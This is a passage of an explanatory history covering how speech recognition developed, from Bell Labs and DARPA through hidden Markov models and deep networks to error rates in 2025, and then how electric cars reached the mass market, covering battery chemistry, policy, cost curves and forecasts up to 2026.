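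Pierce was right about the quality of the experiments, and McCarthy admitted that their results were often obscure. Pierce was also right that general recognition was a long way off. But he was wrong to call it impossible without something like a native speaker's intelligence. The dictation programs of the 1990s and the phones of the early 2010s had nothing like that intelligence, yet they transcribed fairly general speech. They did need context, as he had said, but most of what they used was a table of which words tend to follow which. The belief that transcription requires understanding lasted at Bell Labs until at least 1989, when a researcher there wrote in *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* that transcription was "arguably impossible" without some grasp of the message.

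The letter damaged the field. Bell Labs stopped its work on speech recognition, and Furui recalls that a researcher on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it some years later. Liberman says that most American companies and academics either worked only on very limited problems or stayed out of the field. He may overstate the halt a little, since within two years of the letter the US defence department had begun the largest speech programme up to then.

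### Templates and Harpy

Many speech recognisers of the 1970s worked by template matching. The user first spoke every word in the vocabulary, and the machine stored a template for each, recording how the energy at different frequencies changed over time. It then compared each new word with all the templates and picked the closest. Since people vary the speed at which they say a word, the program stretched and squeezed the timing of each template to find the best fit.

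This worked quite well for one person speaking one word at a time. *A Speaker-Independent Digit-Recognition System*, a Bell Labs paper, cites about 92% accuracy on 561 separate words for a system that researchers had carefully trained for one speaker. Many such systems did far worse with other speakers. Continuous speech was harder still, because words run together and each sound changes with its neighbours.

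In 1971 the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, began a five-year, $15 million programme to get past these limits. It asked for a system that could handle connected speech from cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. The system had to respond correctly to at least 90% of utterances, but could take a few times as long as the speech to do so.

Five institutions took part. According to the IEEE slides, Carnegie Mellon's two systems, Harpy and Hearsay-II, reached 95% and 74%, two other contractors reached 44% and 24%, and the remaining two did not finish. Some contemporaries rated Hearsay-II nearly as accurate as Harpy, though slower. Harpy's 95% is the share of responses with the right meaning. On the stricter test of getting the sentence right, the steering committee's *Speech understanding systems* (1977) reports 91% for Harpy with five speakers.

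Harpy cut each utterance into segments averaging a twentieth of a second and compared them with 98 stored sounds. It then looked for the best path through a network containing every sentence its grammar allowed. Checking every path would have taken too long, so at each step it kept the most promising partial sentences and dropped the others, a method called beam search. Harpy relied heavily on the grammar to limit the possible sentences. A small grammar in the IEEE slides, for moving coloured blocks, permits only 504 sentences. Harpy's own grammar, for searching a collection of documents, was larger, but speakers still had to keep to it.

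Harpy met the programme's speed target, but the funders had set that target for computers that did not exist yet. The target allowed about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech, and Harpy needed roughly a tenth of that. On the computer it ran on, Harpy still took 80 seconds to process each second of speech.

The result surprised people who expected progress to come from encoding more expert knowledge. Hearsay-II had separate modules for sounds, words, grammar and meaning, which shared hypotheses through a common "blackboard" and corrected one another's errors. Harpy put everything into one network and searched it. In 1976 Raj Reddy, who led the Carnegie Mellon group, predicted that a $20,000 system for connected speech would be possible within ten years. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, written with Xuedong Huang and James Baker, he concedes that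 it took longer, though the eventual systems cost far less. DARPA meanwhile stopped funding speech recognition for about ten years.

### Recognition as a problem of probability

Another approach was already under way. IBM started a continuous-speech group early in 1972, as Jelinek (2009) recounts, and Fred Jelinek became its leading figure. At Carnegie Mellon, James and Janet Baker built a system called Dragon on similar principles. Both groups borrowed from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which treats a received signal as a message that noise has garbled. The speaker's words are the message, and the recogniser has to work out which words most probably produced the sound. If X is the sound and W a possible string of words, the recogniser looks for the W that gives the largest value of

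P(X | W) × P(W).

An acoustic model provides the first term, which is how likely the sound would be if the speaker had said those words. A language model provides the second, which is how likely anyone is to say those words.

Suppose a caller to an airline names a city and the sound fits "Austin" slightly better than "Boston". The acoustic model gives 0.6 for Austin and 0.4 for Boston, but in past calls 3% of callers asked for Boston and 1% for Austin. Multiplying the two figures for each city gives 0.006 for Austin and 0.012 for Boston, so the recogniser chooses Boston without any understanding of the request, which is the guessing that Pierce described. (These numbers are invented, but telephone systems of the 1990s did confuse the two cities.)

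The acoustic model was usually a hidden Markov model. The IEEE slides illustrate the idea with a weather example. Someone who cannot see the sky, but knows whether a friend watched television, shopped or went hiking each day, can work out the most likely sequence of rainy and sunny days. To do this, they need to know how often one kind of weather follows another and how often the friend does each activity in each kind of weather. In speech, the hidden states are successive parts of each sound, and the observations are measurements the computer takes of the signal every hundredth of a second.

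The computer learned these probabilities from recordings with transcripts, so researchers did not have to set them by hand or mark where each sound began and ended. It estimated which state had produced each moment of sound, adjusted the probabilities to fit, and repeated both steps until the probabilities stopped changing much. More recordings therefore improved the model, whereas they did not improve rules written by experts.

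Most groups built the language model by counting word sequences in large amounts of text. A trigram model estimates the probability of each word from the two before it. Random text from a trigram model trained on Shakespeare includes "What is the great cannon to the land withal", which sounds right for a few words at a time but means nothing. The probabilities were still good enough to help a recogniser choose between words that sound alike.

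The remaining difficulty was the search. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words there are about 10^43 possible ten-word strings, far too many to score one by one. But in a Markov model what happens next depends only on the present state, so a computer needs to keep only the best route to each state at each moment. It can also discard unpromising states, as Harpy did.

Many linguists and AI researchers disliked the statistical approach. Noam Chomsky had argued in 1957 that a statistical model would rate "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order as equally improbable, because neither had ever occurred, even though only the first is grammatical. Liberman notes that later work showed this is not true of all statistical models. In the late 1970s a student at MIT told Liberman that an AI professor there had said, "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a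 mistake." The reply Reddy and his co-authors give to the linguists seems right. Researchers only had to believe that treating language as a Markov process was a good enough approximation for choosing between words, whether or not language really is one.

In 1987 Kai-Fu Lee, a student of Reddy's, combined hidden Markov models with beam search in a system called Sphinx. He trained it on recordings of many people, which enabled it to recognise continuous speech from speakers who weren't in the recordings. Earlier systems for continuous speech had to be trained for each new user.

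### Shared tests and word error rate

When DARPA returned to speech in the mid-1980s, its programme manager Charles Wayne had to convince sceptics that the money would not be wasted in the way Pierce had described. He gave every group the same recordings to train on, then tested them all on new ones and scored the results automatically. IBM's group had used much the same method internally. One early task, Resource Management, used about 25,000 spoken requests about naval ships, recorded by 160 speakers and drawn from a vocabulary of roughly 900 words. The groups went through six rounds of tests between March 1987 and June 1990, with only a few days to return their answers each time.

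The constant testing showed which methods worked, which directly addressed Pierce's complaint that nobody learned anything from a failed system. Some researchers complained that it was like being back in kindergarten, but Liberman thinks the record of gradual progress kept funding stable for decades before there was a really popular product.

The usual score is the word error rate. A program lines up the recogniser's output with a correct transcript and counts the words it got wrong (S), the words it missed (D) and the words it added (I). It divides the total by N, the number of words actually spoken:

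WER = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose someone dictates this 20-word request: "Please send the revised budget to the finance office in Boston before noon on Friday and copy me in too." The recogniser returns: "Please send the revised budget to finance office in Austin before noon on a Friday and coffee me in too." It has replaced "Boston" and "copy", missed a "the" and added an "a". Four errors in 20 words give an error rate of 20%. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

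Word error rate counts every mistake equally, however much harm it does. In the example, the missing "the" does no harm, while "Austin" may send the budget to the wrong city. Ian Beaver writes in Interactive AI Magazine that a system with a 1% error rate can fail if it gets the important words wrong, and that people can manage well with 15% if the errors are trivial or other software corrects them. Researchers kept using the measure anyway because they hadn't agreed on a better one and it allowed comparisons over many years.

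### Dictation as a false start

In 1997 Dragon Systems, which the Bakers had founded in 1982, released a product that looked like Pierce's phonetic typewriter. Dragon NaturallySpeaking ran on an ordinary PC, accepted continuous speech at about 100 words a minute and had a vocabulary of 23,000 words. It cost $695, and the buyer first had to read aloud to it for about 45 minutes. The company's policy was to produce the best recognition that would run in real time on the desktop computers of the day, so its product improved as computers did. Reddy and his co-authors, including James Baker, do not claim that Dragon had better algorithms than anyone else.

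Spicer calls it a blockbuster, and it did find loyal users, particularly in medicine and law. In *Naturally speaking*, a letter to a family-practice journal, the doctor Charles Morris (2000) reported that after half an hour of training the software made no more errors than his human transcriptionist, as long as he spoke clearly. It typed "This is the testicles of the CIA" when he said at top speed that this was a test of how fast he could talk.

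Dictation was a false start in the mild sense that it stayed marginal for most of its intended users. Most office workers went on typing. The Belgian company Lernout & Hauspie bought Dragon Systems in 2000 and filed for bankruptcy later that year after an accounting scandal. The scandal was unrelated to the quality of the software, which survived under other owners.

The time it takes to correct mistakes explains a good part of this. Suppose someone dictates 100 words in a minute and each error takes ten seconds to find and fix. A reasonable typist needs 150 seconds to type the same words. At a 10% error rate, dictation takes 160 seconds with corrections, slightly longer than typing. At 5% it takes 110 seconds, and at 2% only 80. McCarthy was right that people talk much faster than they type, but the advantage disappears if they spend the time they save fixing the text. The calculation was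 different for people with injured wrists and for doctors who would otherwise pay a typist, and these were the people who kept using the software.

Speech recognition over the telephone did better commercially because the task was easier. A caller only had to name a city, a film or a company, and the program could repeat the question if it was unsure of the answer. Designers learned to let experienced callers interrupt and to give confused callers a hint. These systems were useful, though few people liked them.

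Specialists disagreed in the 1990s about what it would take to improve speech recognition further. In *Speech recognition technology*, Stephen Levinson introduced two conference papers that put machines' error rate at about ten times that of people and predicted that small improvements would close the gap. Levinson thought the gap was much larger, that closing it required a revolution in thinking, and that companies were selling a deficient technology too soon. Over the next 20 years, neither side proved entirely right.

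### The plateau and deep networks

The hardest of the widely used tests was Switchboard, a collection of unscripted telephone conversations between strangers, who mumble, interrupt each other and abandon sentences. In the mid-1990s a good system got about 43% of the words wrong. By 2004 the best research systems had cut that to around 15% through more data and many small refinements, but they improved very little for the rest of the decade.

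Extrapolating the trend in 2009 gave reason for pessimism, and the specialists in Moore and Marxer's surveys were most pessimistic that year. Liberman was more optimistic in 2010, arguing that small improvements had already made recognition quite workable in many applications "without any major breakthroughs".

A breakthrough began around 2009, when researchers at the University of Toronto, and then at Microsoft, started using deep neural networks in the acoustic model. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable weights, which are set by training on examples. A deep one passes its input through many layers. The older acoustic models described the sound of each state with a mixture of bell-shaped curves. The new network took in a short stretch of sound and directly estimated the probability of each state. In 2011 a Microsoft team trained both kinds of model on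 the same 309 hours of recordings. The neural network cut the error rate on Switchboard from 23.6% to 16.1%, or by about a third.

The neural network replaced one component of the systems engineers already had, while the hidden Markov models, the language models and the search stayed in place. Levinson was right that small refinements would not be enough, but 30 years of them had built the system that the network went into. The change also depended on shared recordings and faster computers that had become available in the meantime.

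Later systems dropped most of the old structure. An end-to-end model is a single network that turns sound into text, with no separate dictionary of pronunciations and no hidden Markov model. One early method has the network output a letter or a blank for every short slice of sound, which might give

H H H _ E _ L L _ L _ _ _ O O.

A rule merges repeated letters and then removes the blanks, leaving HELLO. The blank between the two groups of L preserves the double letter. During training, the computer adds up the probabilities of all sequences that reduce to the right text, so again nobody has to mark where each letter occurs in the recording.

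These models need a great deal of audio. Microsoft's 2011 comparison used 309 hours, a respectable amount for research at the time. OpenAI trained its Whisper model, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours (nearly 78 years) of transcribed recordings from the internet.

### The claims of human parity

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity on conversational speech. Its error rate on the Switchboard test was 5.9%, the same as that of professional transcribers given the same recordings. In March 2017 IBM reported 5.5% but declined to claim parity, because the transcribers it had tested made fewer mistakes than Microsoft's transcribers. Both companies also used a second test, CallHome, which contains calls between friends and relatives.

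| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.9% | about 11% |
| Microsoft's human transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's human transcribers | 5.1% | 6.8% |

The human error rates differ mainly because the two companies had people work in different ways. Microsoft sent the recordings through its usual commercial process, in which one person transcribed the call and another checked it. IBM had several experts transcribe the same calls independently, had another person check the work, and took the best result. Researchers had long quoted an even lower human error rate, about 4%. So "human" accuracy depends on how much time and care goes into the transcription, and on CallHome the two human estimates differ by more than the two companies' systems did.

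In August 2017 Microsoft reached a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard, matching IBM's figure for human transcribers. But IBM's researchers pointed out that 36 of the test's 40 speakers also appeared in the training recordings, which gave the systems an advantage they would not have with unfamiliar speakers. On CallHome, IBM's own system still made about 50% more errors than its best transcribers. It seems fair to conclude that by 2017 machines equalled paid transcribers doing ordinary work on one kind of American telephone call, which was a large achievement but much narrower than the headlines suggested.

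After a talk at NTT in about 1990, someone asked Furui how long speech recognition would take to match human listeners, and he said he needed another 20 years. In 2015, he wrote that useful systems were common but still nowhere near human performance.

### Why usefulness came suddenly

Millions of people were already talking to their phones by the time Microsoft and IBM were arguing over fractions of a percentage point in error rates. The public had noticed very little for decades, then a rapid change, but error rates fell more gradually, though faster after 2010. Arithmetic explains part of this difference. If each word has the same chance p of being right, and errors are independent, a sentence of n words has no errors with probability p^n.

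| Word accuracy | Five-word command with no errors | 20-word sentence with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 85% | 44% | 4% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

Early gains in accuracy barely change the last column of the table. Going from 57% accuracy, roughly the Switchboard level of the mid-1990s, to 75% is a big step in the laboratory, but it raises the share of perfect 20-word sentences only from about 1 in 75,000 to 1 in 300, so the user still has to correct practically every sentence. Going from 75% to 95% raises the share to more than a third. The table also suggests why people used speech for short commands and searches before they used it for long messages.

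Real errors tend to cluster rather than occur independently, as in a burst of noise or an unfamiliar name, and some speakers get many more than others. For the same average accuracy, more sentences therefore come out perfect than the table shows, and their share rises less steeply as accuracy improves. An average can also hide a group of people for whom the system hardly works. Not every use requires perfection, as Beaver's example of 15% shows. The threshold is different for each task, so wide adoption came as one task after another became worth doing by voice.

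Speech recognition also became cheaper and more convenient as it became more accurate. In 1997 a customer paid $695 and trained the program for 45 minutes. From 2008 Google offered free voice search on phones, with no training needed and the heavy computation done in its data centres. Because phones are awkward to type on, speech was worth using there even at lower accuracy. Google could use each spoken request to improve its models, and it could learn from billions of typed searches what people were likely to ask for. It is hard to say how much of the sudden growth came from better recognition and how much from the phone, but a recogniser of 1997 quality would probably still have annoyed most phone users.

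### Accuracy in 2025

Transcription is now routine. The textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* lists automatic captions for films and live discussions among its ordinary uses. Systems now make very few errors on clear, scripted English. Nvidia reported an error rate of 1.6% on audiobook recordings for Canary-Qwen, a model it released in July 2025. The same model's error rate was about 10% on recordings of meetings and on a set of company earnings calls chosen for their range of accents. That is well above the rates Microsoft and IBM were celebrating in 2017, because these recordings are harder to transcribe.

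Noise also still causes errors. When Nvidia added background noise to the audiobook recordings, the error rate rose to roughly 10% when the noise was as strong as the voice and about 30% when it was three times as strong. Pierce's passenger on the noisy train would probably still do better than the software, at least with a conversation in her own language.

Accents can make as much difference as noise. In 2020 researchers at Stanford tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans. The average error rate was 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers. Newer models have trained on more varied speech, so those rates are probably out of date. But error rates are still likely to be higher than the headline figures for any group that is scarce in the training recordings.

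Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have very few transcribed recordings. At a UNESCO conference on language technology, many participants assumed that speech recognition was solved for English and only had to be extended to other languages. A Language Log post, *The right boot of the warner of the baron*, objected that it was not fully solved even for English, and that the remaining faults would also make it harder to extend to other languages.

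In November 2025 Meta released speech recognition models for more than 1,600 languages, including some 500 that it said no speech recogniser had covered before. For 78% of all the languages, its largest model got fewer than 10% of the characters wrong. Getting characters right is easier than getting whole words right. If errors fell at random across five-letter words, a 10% character error rate would put a mistake in about four words out of ten, which is close to the word error rate for English telephone conversations in the mid-1990s.

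## How did electric cars reach the mass market?

American factories built 1,575 electric cars in 1900, against 1,681 steam cars and 936 that ran on petrol. Electric cars were quiet, gave off no fumes and needed no hand crank. Their range of 30 or 40 miles mattered little while few good roads led out of town. Petrol cars then improved faster. Henry Ford introduced the Model T in 1908, and by 1912 a petrol car could cost $650 when an electric roadster cost $1,750. Drivers travelling between towns could buy petrol at a general store, whereas most farms had no electricity. In 1912 Cadillac introduced the starter motor, which replaced the hand crank and took away the electric car's last clear advantage.

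Thomas Edison spent most of that decade on a nickel-iron battery meant to solve the range problem. He withdrew the first version because it leaked, and the Model T was already on sale when the improved version came out in 1909.

### Revivals with the same battery

Interest in electric cars returned whenever smog or the price of oil became a political problem. In 1976 Congress funded research and demonstrations over President Ford's veto. Chrysler and General Electric built the ETV-1 in 1979, with 18 lead-acid batteries, a top speed of 65 mph and a claimed range of 70 to 120 miles. Ten years later, advanced prototypes typically had a range of 90 miles and a top speed of 60 mph, according to *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate* (Collantes and Sperling, 2008).

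Electric cars had stopped improving because their batteries had. A conventional lead-acid battery stored about 35 watt-hours per kilogram, against 2,000 for petrol. (The petrol figure seems to allow for the energy an engine wastes as heat, since the fuel itself holds about six times as much.) An electric car uses very roughly 250 watt-hours per mile, so it needs 50 kilowatt-hours to travel 200 miles. A lead-acid battery that stored this much would weigh 1,430 kg, as much as a small car, and carrying it would take still more energy.

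### California's mandate and the EV1

On 3 January 1990 General Motors showed a two-seat electric prototype, the Impact, at the Los Angeles Auto Show. Its chairman, Roger Smith, said it could reach 60 mph in eight seconds and go 124 miles on a charge. He also acknowledged its main fault, which was that the batteries would need replacing about every 20,000 miles, at $1,500 a set.

Staff at the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-quality regulator, had recently concluded in an internal report that battery cars held little promise. Don Drachand, who ran the board's vehicle emissions division, changed his plans after driving the Impact. He already believed that California could not meet its clean-air goals without zero-emission cars, and the Impact was one that worked. In September 1990 the board adopted a rule requiring zero-emission vehicles to make up 2% of each large carmaker's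 sales from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. A company that fell short could pay $5,000 for each missing car.

The carmakers objected only mildly, because the quotas were a small part of a large set of emission rules and would not apply for eight years. General Motors privately expected the Impact to make up about 0.5% of its sales.

The board's staff had not studied who would buy the cars. They estimated that an electric car would cost $1,350 more than a petrol one, or at most $3,500, and assumed that savings on maintenance would pay for replacement batteries. Andrew Wortman, a board member with a background in industry, told the hearing that owners would have to spend three to four thousand dollars on batteries every 15 months. Nobody seconded his motion to remove the quotas. Drachand's staff agreed that lead-acid batteries were not good enough, but they expected the electronics industry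 and the mandate itself to produce much better ones. The electronics industry eventually did, but it took far longer than they had expected.

In January 1991 Chrysler, Ford and General Motors formed a joint battery research programme. The National Academies describe it as part of a revival of interest that the mandate had caused. Its first phase cost $189 million, half of it from the government, according to the National Research Council.

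General Motors put the Impact into production in 1996 as the EV1. The first version carried up to 18.7 kWh of lead-acid batteries, which at 35 watt-hours per kilogram comes to more than half a tonne of the car's 1.4 tonnes. It could go 55 miles by today's official American test, and a 1999 version with nickel-metal hydride batteries could go 105. General Motors built 1,117 EV1s, and Toyota leased or sold 1,484 electric RAV4s in California under the same rules.

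The batteries also wore out long before the motors did. *Public Policy, Industrial Innovation, and the Zero-Emission Vehicle* (Business History Review, 2020) treats this mismatch as a basic problem for carmakers, since it favoured whoever made the replacement batteries. It says General Motors and Toyota both tried to limit the risk through their dealings with Ovonic, a nickel-metal hydride battery company.

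In 2000 the regulator asked three battery specialists whether good enough batteries would be available by 2003. Anderman, Kalhammer and MacArthur (2000), in *Advanced Batteries for Electric Vehicles*, thought nickel-metal hydride batteries could last ten years or 100,000 miles. They seem to have been right, because almost 500 of the Toyotas were still in use in 2012. But they expected a typical four- or five-seat car to go only 75 to 100 miles on a charge, with a battery costing $9,500 to $13,000 at the volumes the rule required. Even in mass production, advanced batteries would cost about $5,000 too much for an electric car to match a petrol car's lifetime cost.

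By then the regulator had already retreated once. In 1996, after an earlier panel reached similar conclusions, it dropped the quotas for the years before 2003. Later changes let carmakers earn credits with hybrids and hydrogen cars instead. Legal Planet's *California's Electric Car Culture* (2024) attributes the failure to technology that advanced more slowly than the regulator had expected. A Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *Will California's second zero-emissions car mandate avoid the failures of the first?* (2022), blames the regulator for killing a plan that could have ended dependence on petrol much sooner.

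The Public Policy Institute of California (2007) criticised the state for tying its goals too closely to one immature technology, and then for changing the rules so much that companies could not judge future demand. The battery panel's figures better support the first criticism. A stricter board could have put more electric cars on the road, but carmakers would have lost thousands of dollars on each one, and most drivers would still have wanted a petrol car for longer trips.

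### Lithium-ion cells and the buyers who paid for them

Anderman and colleagues also looked at lithium-ion batteries for cars. These lasted only two to four years in tests and would at first cost more than nickel-metal hydride batteries. The panel thought they could become cheaper only with less expensive materials and fast, automated factories. It considered a breakthrough in the cost of advanced batteries unlikely for six to eight years. This was a good forecast, although small lithium-ion cells were already being mass-produced for another purpose.

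In a charged lithium-ion cell, lithium sits between the layers of a graphite electrode. When the cell powers a motor, each lithium atom gives up an electron, which travels through the motor's circuit. The remaining charged atom, an ion, crosses a liquid inside the cell and settles in a second electrode made of a metal compound. Charging reverses both movements. Lithium is the lightest metal, and the cell produces about 3.6 volts, compared with 2 for lead-acid and 1.2 for nickel-metal hydride. Since energy is charge multiplied by voltage, a lithium-ion battery can store several times as much energy as those batteries at the same weight. The electrodes change little as the ions move in and out, so a well-made cell can last for a thousand charges or more.

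Stanley Whittingham developed an early rechargeable lithium battery at Exxon in the 1970s, when the oil company was looking for other sources of income. Exxon gave up the project within about a decade. Sony sold the first commercial lithium-ion cells in 1991, for its video cameras.

Electronics companies could pay far more per kilowatt-hour for batteries than carmakers could. A laptop needs a battery of about 50 watt-hours. At $1,000 per kWh, that adds $50 to the cost of a computer that might sell for $1,500. At the same price, a 50 kWh car battery would cost $50,000. For two decades, sales of cameras, phones and laptops therefore paid for better battery materials and larger factories, whether or not anyone expected electric cars to succeed. Sony's first cells stored about 80 watt-hours per kilogram, and by the mid-2000s the best laptop cells stored more than 200. Micah Ziegler and Jessika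 Trancik of MIT later estimated that the price of lithium-ion cells fell by about 97% between 1991 and 2018, after inflation.

The table shows how the change affected the cost of a 50 kWh battery. The older costs come from the 2000 panel. The 2026 cost uses the average electric-car battery price from the latest survey by BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, as reported in Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*.

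| Battery | Watt-hours per kg | Weight of 50 kWh | Cost of 50 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-acid, 1990s | 35 | 1,430 kg | $5,000–7,500 |
| Nickel-metal hydride, 2000 | 65–70 | 710–770 kg | $11,000–17,500 |
| Lithium-ion, 2026 | about 160 | about 310 kg | $5,200 |

The older costs are in dollars that were worth nearly twice as much, and they exclude the casing and electronics of the finished pack. Lead-acid batteries were cheap to buy, but owners had to keep replacing them.

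### From the Roadster to the Model 3

AC Propulsion, a small Californian company, linked the EV1 to Tesla. One of its founders, Alan Cocconi, had worked on the Impact. In 2003 the company replaced the lead-acid batteries in its tzero sports car with thousands of laptop cells, and the result persuaded Tesla's founders that such a car could sell.

Tesla's 2008 Roadster used 6,831 of these cells to store 53 kWh, enough for 244 miles in the official test. It cost about $109,000, and Tesla sold only about 2,450. The car was too expensive for the mass market, but it showed that batteries could provide enough range.

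Nissan began with a cheaper car, the Leaf, which went on sale in December 2010. It had five seats and cost $32,780 before a federal tax credit of $7,500. Its official range was 73 miles, less than that of the 1999 EV1. Nissan took ten years to sell 500,000 Leafs.

Tesla's Model S, released in 2012, was a large family car with a range of 265 miles. It cost about $77,000 with the biggest battery, and Tesla began building a network of fast chargers for it the same year. That range did not reach buyers with less money until the Model 3 arrived in 2017. Tesla had promised the Model 3 for $35,000, but the first ones cost about $49,000. The $35,000 version arrived in 2019 and was on sale only briefly. Tesla had sold a million Model 3s by the middle of 2021, and in 2023 a related car, the Model Y, was the best-selling car of any kind in the world.

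### Chinese industrial policy

China's government had been preparing for the same market since 2009. It first subsidised electric buses and taxis in selected cities, then cars for private buyers. Shanghai and Beijing strictly limited new number plates for petrol cars but made plates much easier to get for electric ones. For several years the national government subsidised only vehicles with batteries from an approved list of suppliers, which in practice excluded the leading Korean companies. In 2017 it adopted a system of quotas and tradable credits partly modelled on California's. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated total support from 2009 to 2023 at about $230 billion.

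The policy could build on existing companies, which also came from portable electronics. BYD, now one of the largest makers of electric cars, started in 1995 by making phone batteries. CATL, the largest battery maker, grew out of a company that supplied batteries for phones and music players. Both invested heavily in lithium iron phosphate cells, which store less energy per kilogram than the types Western carmakers preferred but need no nickel or cobalt. By 2025 China was making over 80% of the world's battery cells and nearly 75% of its electric cars, according to the International Energy Agency's annual survey, *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026).

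### The cost curve

Engineers often describe falling costs with a rule that the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published in 1936. Each time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost of a unit falls by about the same percentage, called the learning rate. As a formula,

C(x) = C1 · x^(−b).

Here x is cumulative production, measured in multiples of the starting amount, C1 is the cost at the start and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is

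1 − 2^(−b).

A common estimate of the learning rate for lithium-ion batteries is 18%, which means that 2^(−b) is 0.82 and b is about 0.286. Starting from $1,000 per kWh, the cost falls as follows.

| Doublings | Cumulative production | Cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1,000 |
| 1 | 2 | $820 |
| 2 | 4 | $672 |
| 4 | 16 | $452 |
| 6 | 64 | $304 |
| 8 | 256 | $204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | $137 |

At this rate, halving the cost takes about three and a half doublings of cumulative production, or an elevenfold increase. A tiny industry can do that in a few years, but one that already supplies a quarter of the world's new cars will need much longer.

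BloombergNEF has surveyed battery pack prices since 2010. McKerracher (2025), in *New Record Lows for Battery Prices*, reports that they fell 93% after inflation, from $1,474 per kWh in 2010 to $108 in 2025. To check the formula against these prices, we can use the number of electric cars on the world's roads as a measure of production. That number rose from about 17,000 in 2010 to roughly 80 million at the end of 2025, which is just over 12 doublings. At an 18% learning rate, the price would have fallen to about $131. The actual price of $108 implies a learning rate of about 19%.

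The fit is less impressive if x includes every lithium-ion battery. Because so many phones and laptops already had them by 2010, total production has risen only about seventyfold since then, or six doublings, and the same prices imply a learning rate of about 35%. The rate is this high partly because car packs in 2010 were made in small production runs and cost far more per kWh than laptop cells, so their price had further to fall. A forecaster therefore has to decide which batteries to count and predict how fast production will grow. That prediction is circular, because cheaper batteries also increase sales.

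Battery prices can also fall without costs falling, if manufacturers accept lower profits. McKerracher writes that shrinking margins explain only part of the fall, although each new low brings claims that they explain all of it. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) lists overcapacity and intense competition among the causes, along with the move to lithium iron phosphate.

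BloombergNEF's December 2026 survey put the average battery pack price at $117 per kWh, up 5% and only the second rise since the survey began. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) gives the 2025 price as $111, not the $108 published a year earlier (which would make the rise 8%), apparently because each survey restates old prices in current dollars. BloombergNEF had expected a fall to $105, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025).

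Most of the increase had little to do with cars. Packs for storing electricity on the grid and at data centres rose 23% to $89, while packs for electric vehicles rose 2% to $104. Kothari attributes the rise to demand for storage, American tariffs and changes to Chinese taxes. The average pack cost $88 in China, $130 in Europe and $145 in North America. BloombergNEF expects prices to fall again in 2027, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). One bad year is little evidence about the long-run cost curve, but it shows how easily a forecast for the next 12 months can be wrong.

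### The market in 2025 and 2026

Drivers bought more than 20 million electric cars in 2025, a quarter of all new cars. The International Energy Agency's figures show large differences between the main markets.

| Market | Electric cars sold in 2025 | Share of new cars |
|---|---|---|
| China | over 13 million | nearly 55% |
| Europe | 4.2 million | 28% |
| United States | about 1.5 million | just under 10% |
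| World | over 20 million | 25% |

The IEA counts plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine, as electric. Battery-only cars made up 65% of new electric cars, or about 16% of all new cars. Only about 5% of cars on the road were electric, because people keep cars for many years.

For 2026 the agency expects electric car sales of about 23 million, or 28% of all new cars, with the share reaching one in three in Europe and almost 60% in China. First-quarter sales were 3.9 million, 8% lower than a year before, so to meet the forecast, sales over the rest of the year would have to be nearly a fifth higher than in the same months of 2025. High oil prices after the conflict in the Middle East may increase demand.

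China's electric cars clearly pass the test, because ordinary customers rely on them and rivals have to match them. Chinese brands supplied 60% of the electric cars sold worldwide in 2025, and established carmakers in Europe have brought out cheaper electric models. The United States meets the test less clearly.

### How good were the forecasts?

Forecasts of the early 2010s were too high, and mostly came from people who wanted electric cars to succeed. By the middle of the decade, oil producers and official forecasters were publishing figures for 2035 or 2040 that turned out to be far too low.

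| Forecast or target | What happened |
|---|---|
| Carlos Ghosn, head of Renault and Nissan, around 2010: 10% of world sales in 2020 | About 4% in 2020; passed 10% in 2022 |
| President Obama, 2011: 1 million electric cars on American roads by 2015 | About 400,000 by 2015; 1 million in 2018 |
| A group of governments working with the International Energy Agency, 2013: 20 million on the world's roads by 2020 | About 10 million in 2020; passed 20 million in 2022 |
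| US Energy Information Administration, 2014: about 2% of new American cars in 2040 | About 4% in 2021; just under 10% in 2025 |
| OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, 2015: 46 million on the world's roads in 2040 | Passed in 2024 |
| BP, 2016: about 70 million on the world's roads in 2035 | Passed in 2025 |

The optimists' forecasts were too high by a factor of two or more in the target year, and they looked foolish at the time. But the market reached each of their figures only two or three years late, while the low forecasts were wrong by ten years or more. When sales double about every two years, a forecast of twice the true figure is only about two years early, but one that assumes slow, steady growth falls further behind every year.

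OPEC raised its forecast for the number of electric cars in 2040 from 46 million to 266 million within a year. Even specialists who used learning curves were too cautious. BloombergNEF forecast in 2018 that annual sales would reach 11 million in 2025, but actual sales were nearly twice that.

These forecasts are famous partly because they were wrong, so they may exaggerate how badly forecasters did in general. Older optimistic forecasts had also missed by more than two or three years. Drachand's staff expected a market to take off after 2003. That year, the electricity industry's research institute predicted that savings on fuel and maintenance would cover the higher price of electric-drive vehicles, most of them hybrids, by 2010 (Shepard, 2003, *EPRI Releases New Electric-Drive Vehicle Study*). Optimistic forecasts became roughly right only once carmakers had a battery that was good enough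 and getting cheaper each year.

### Did policy or technology produce the arrival?

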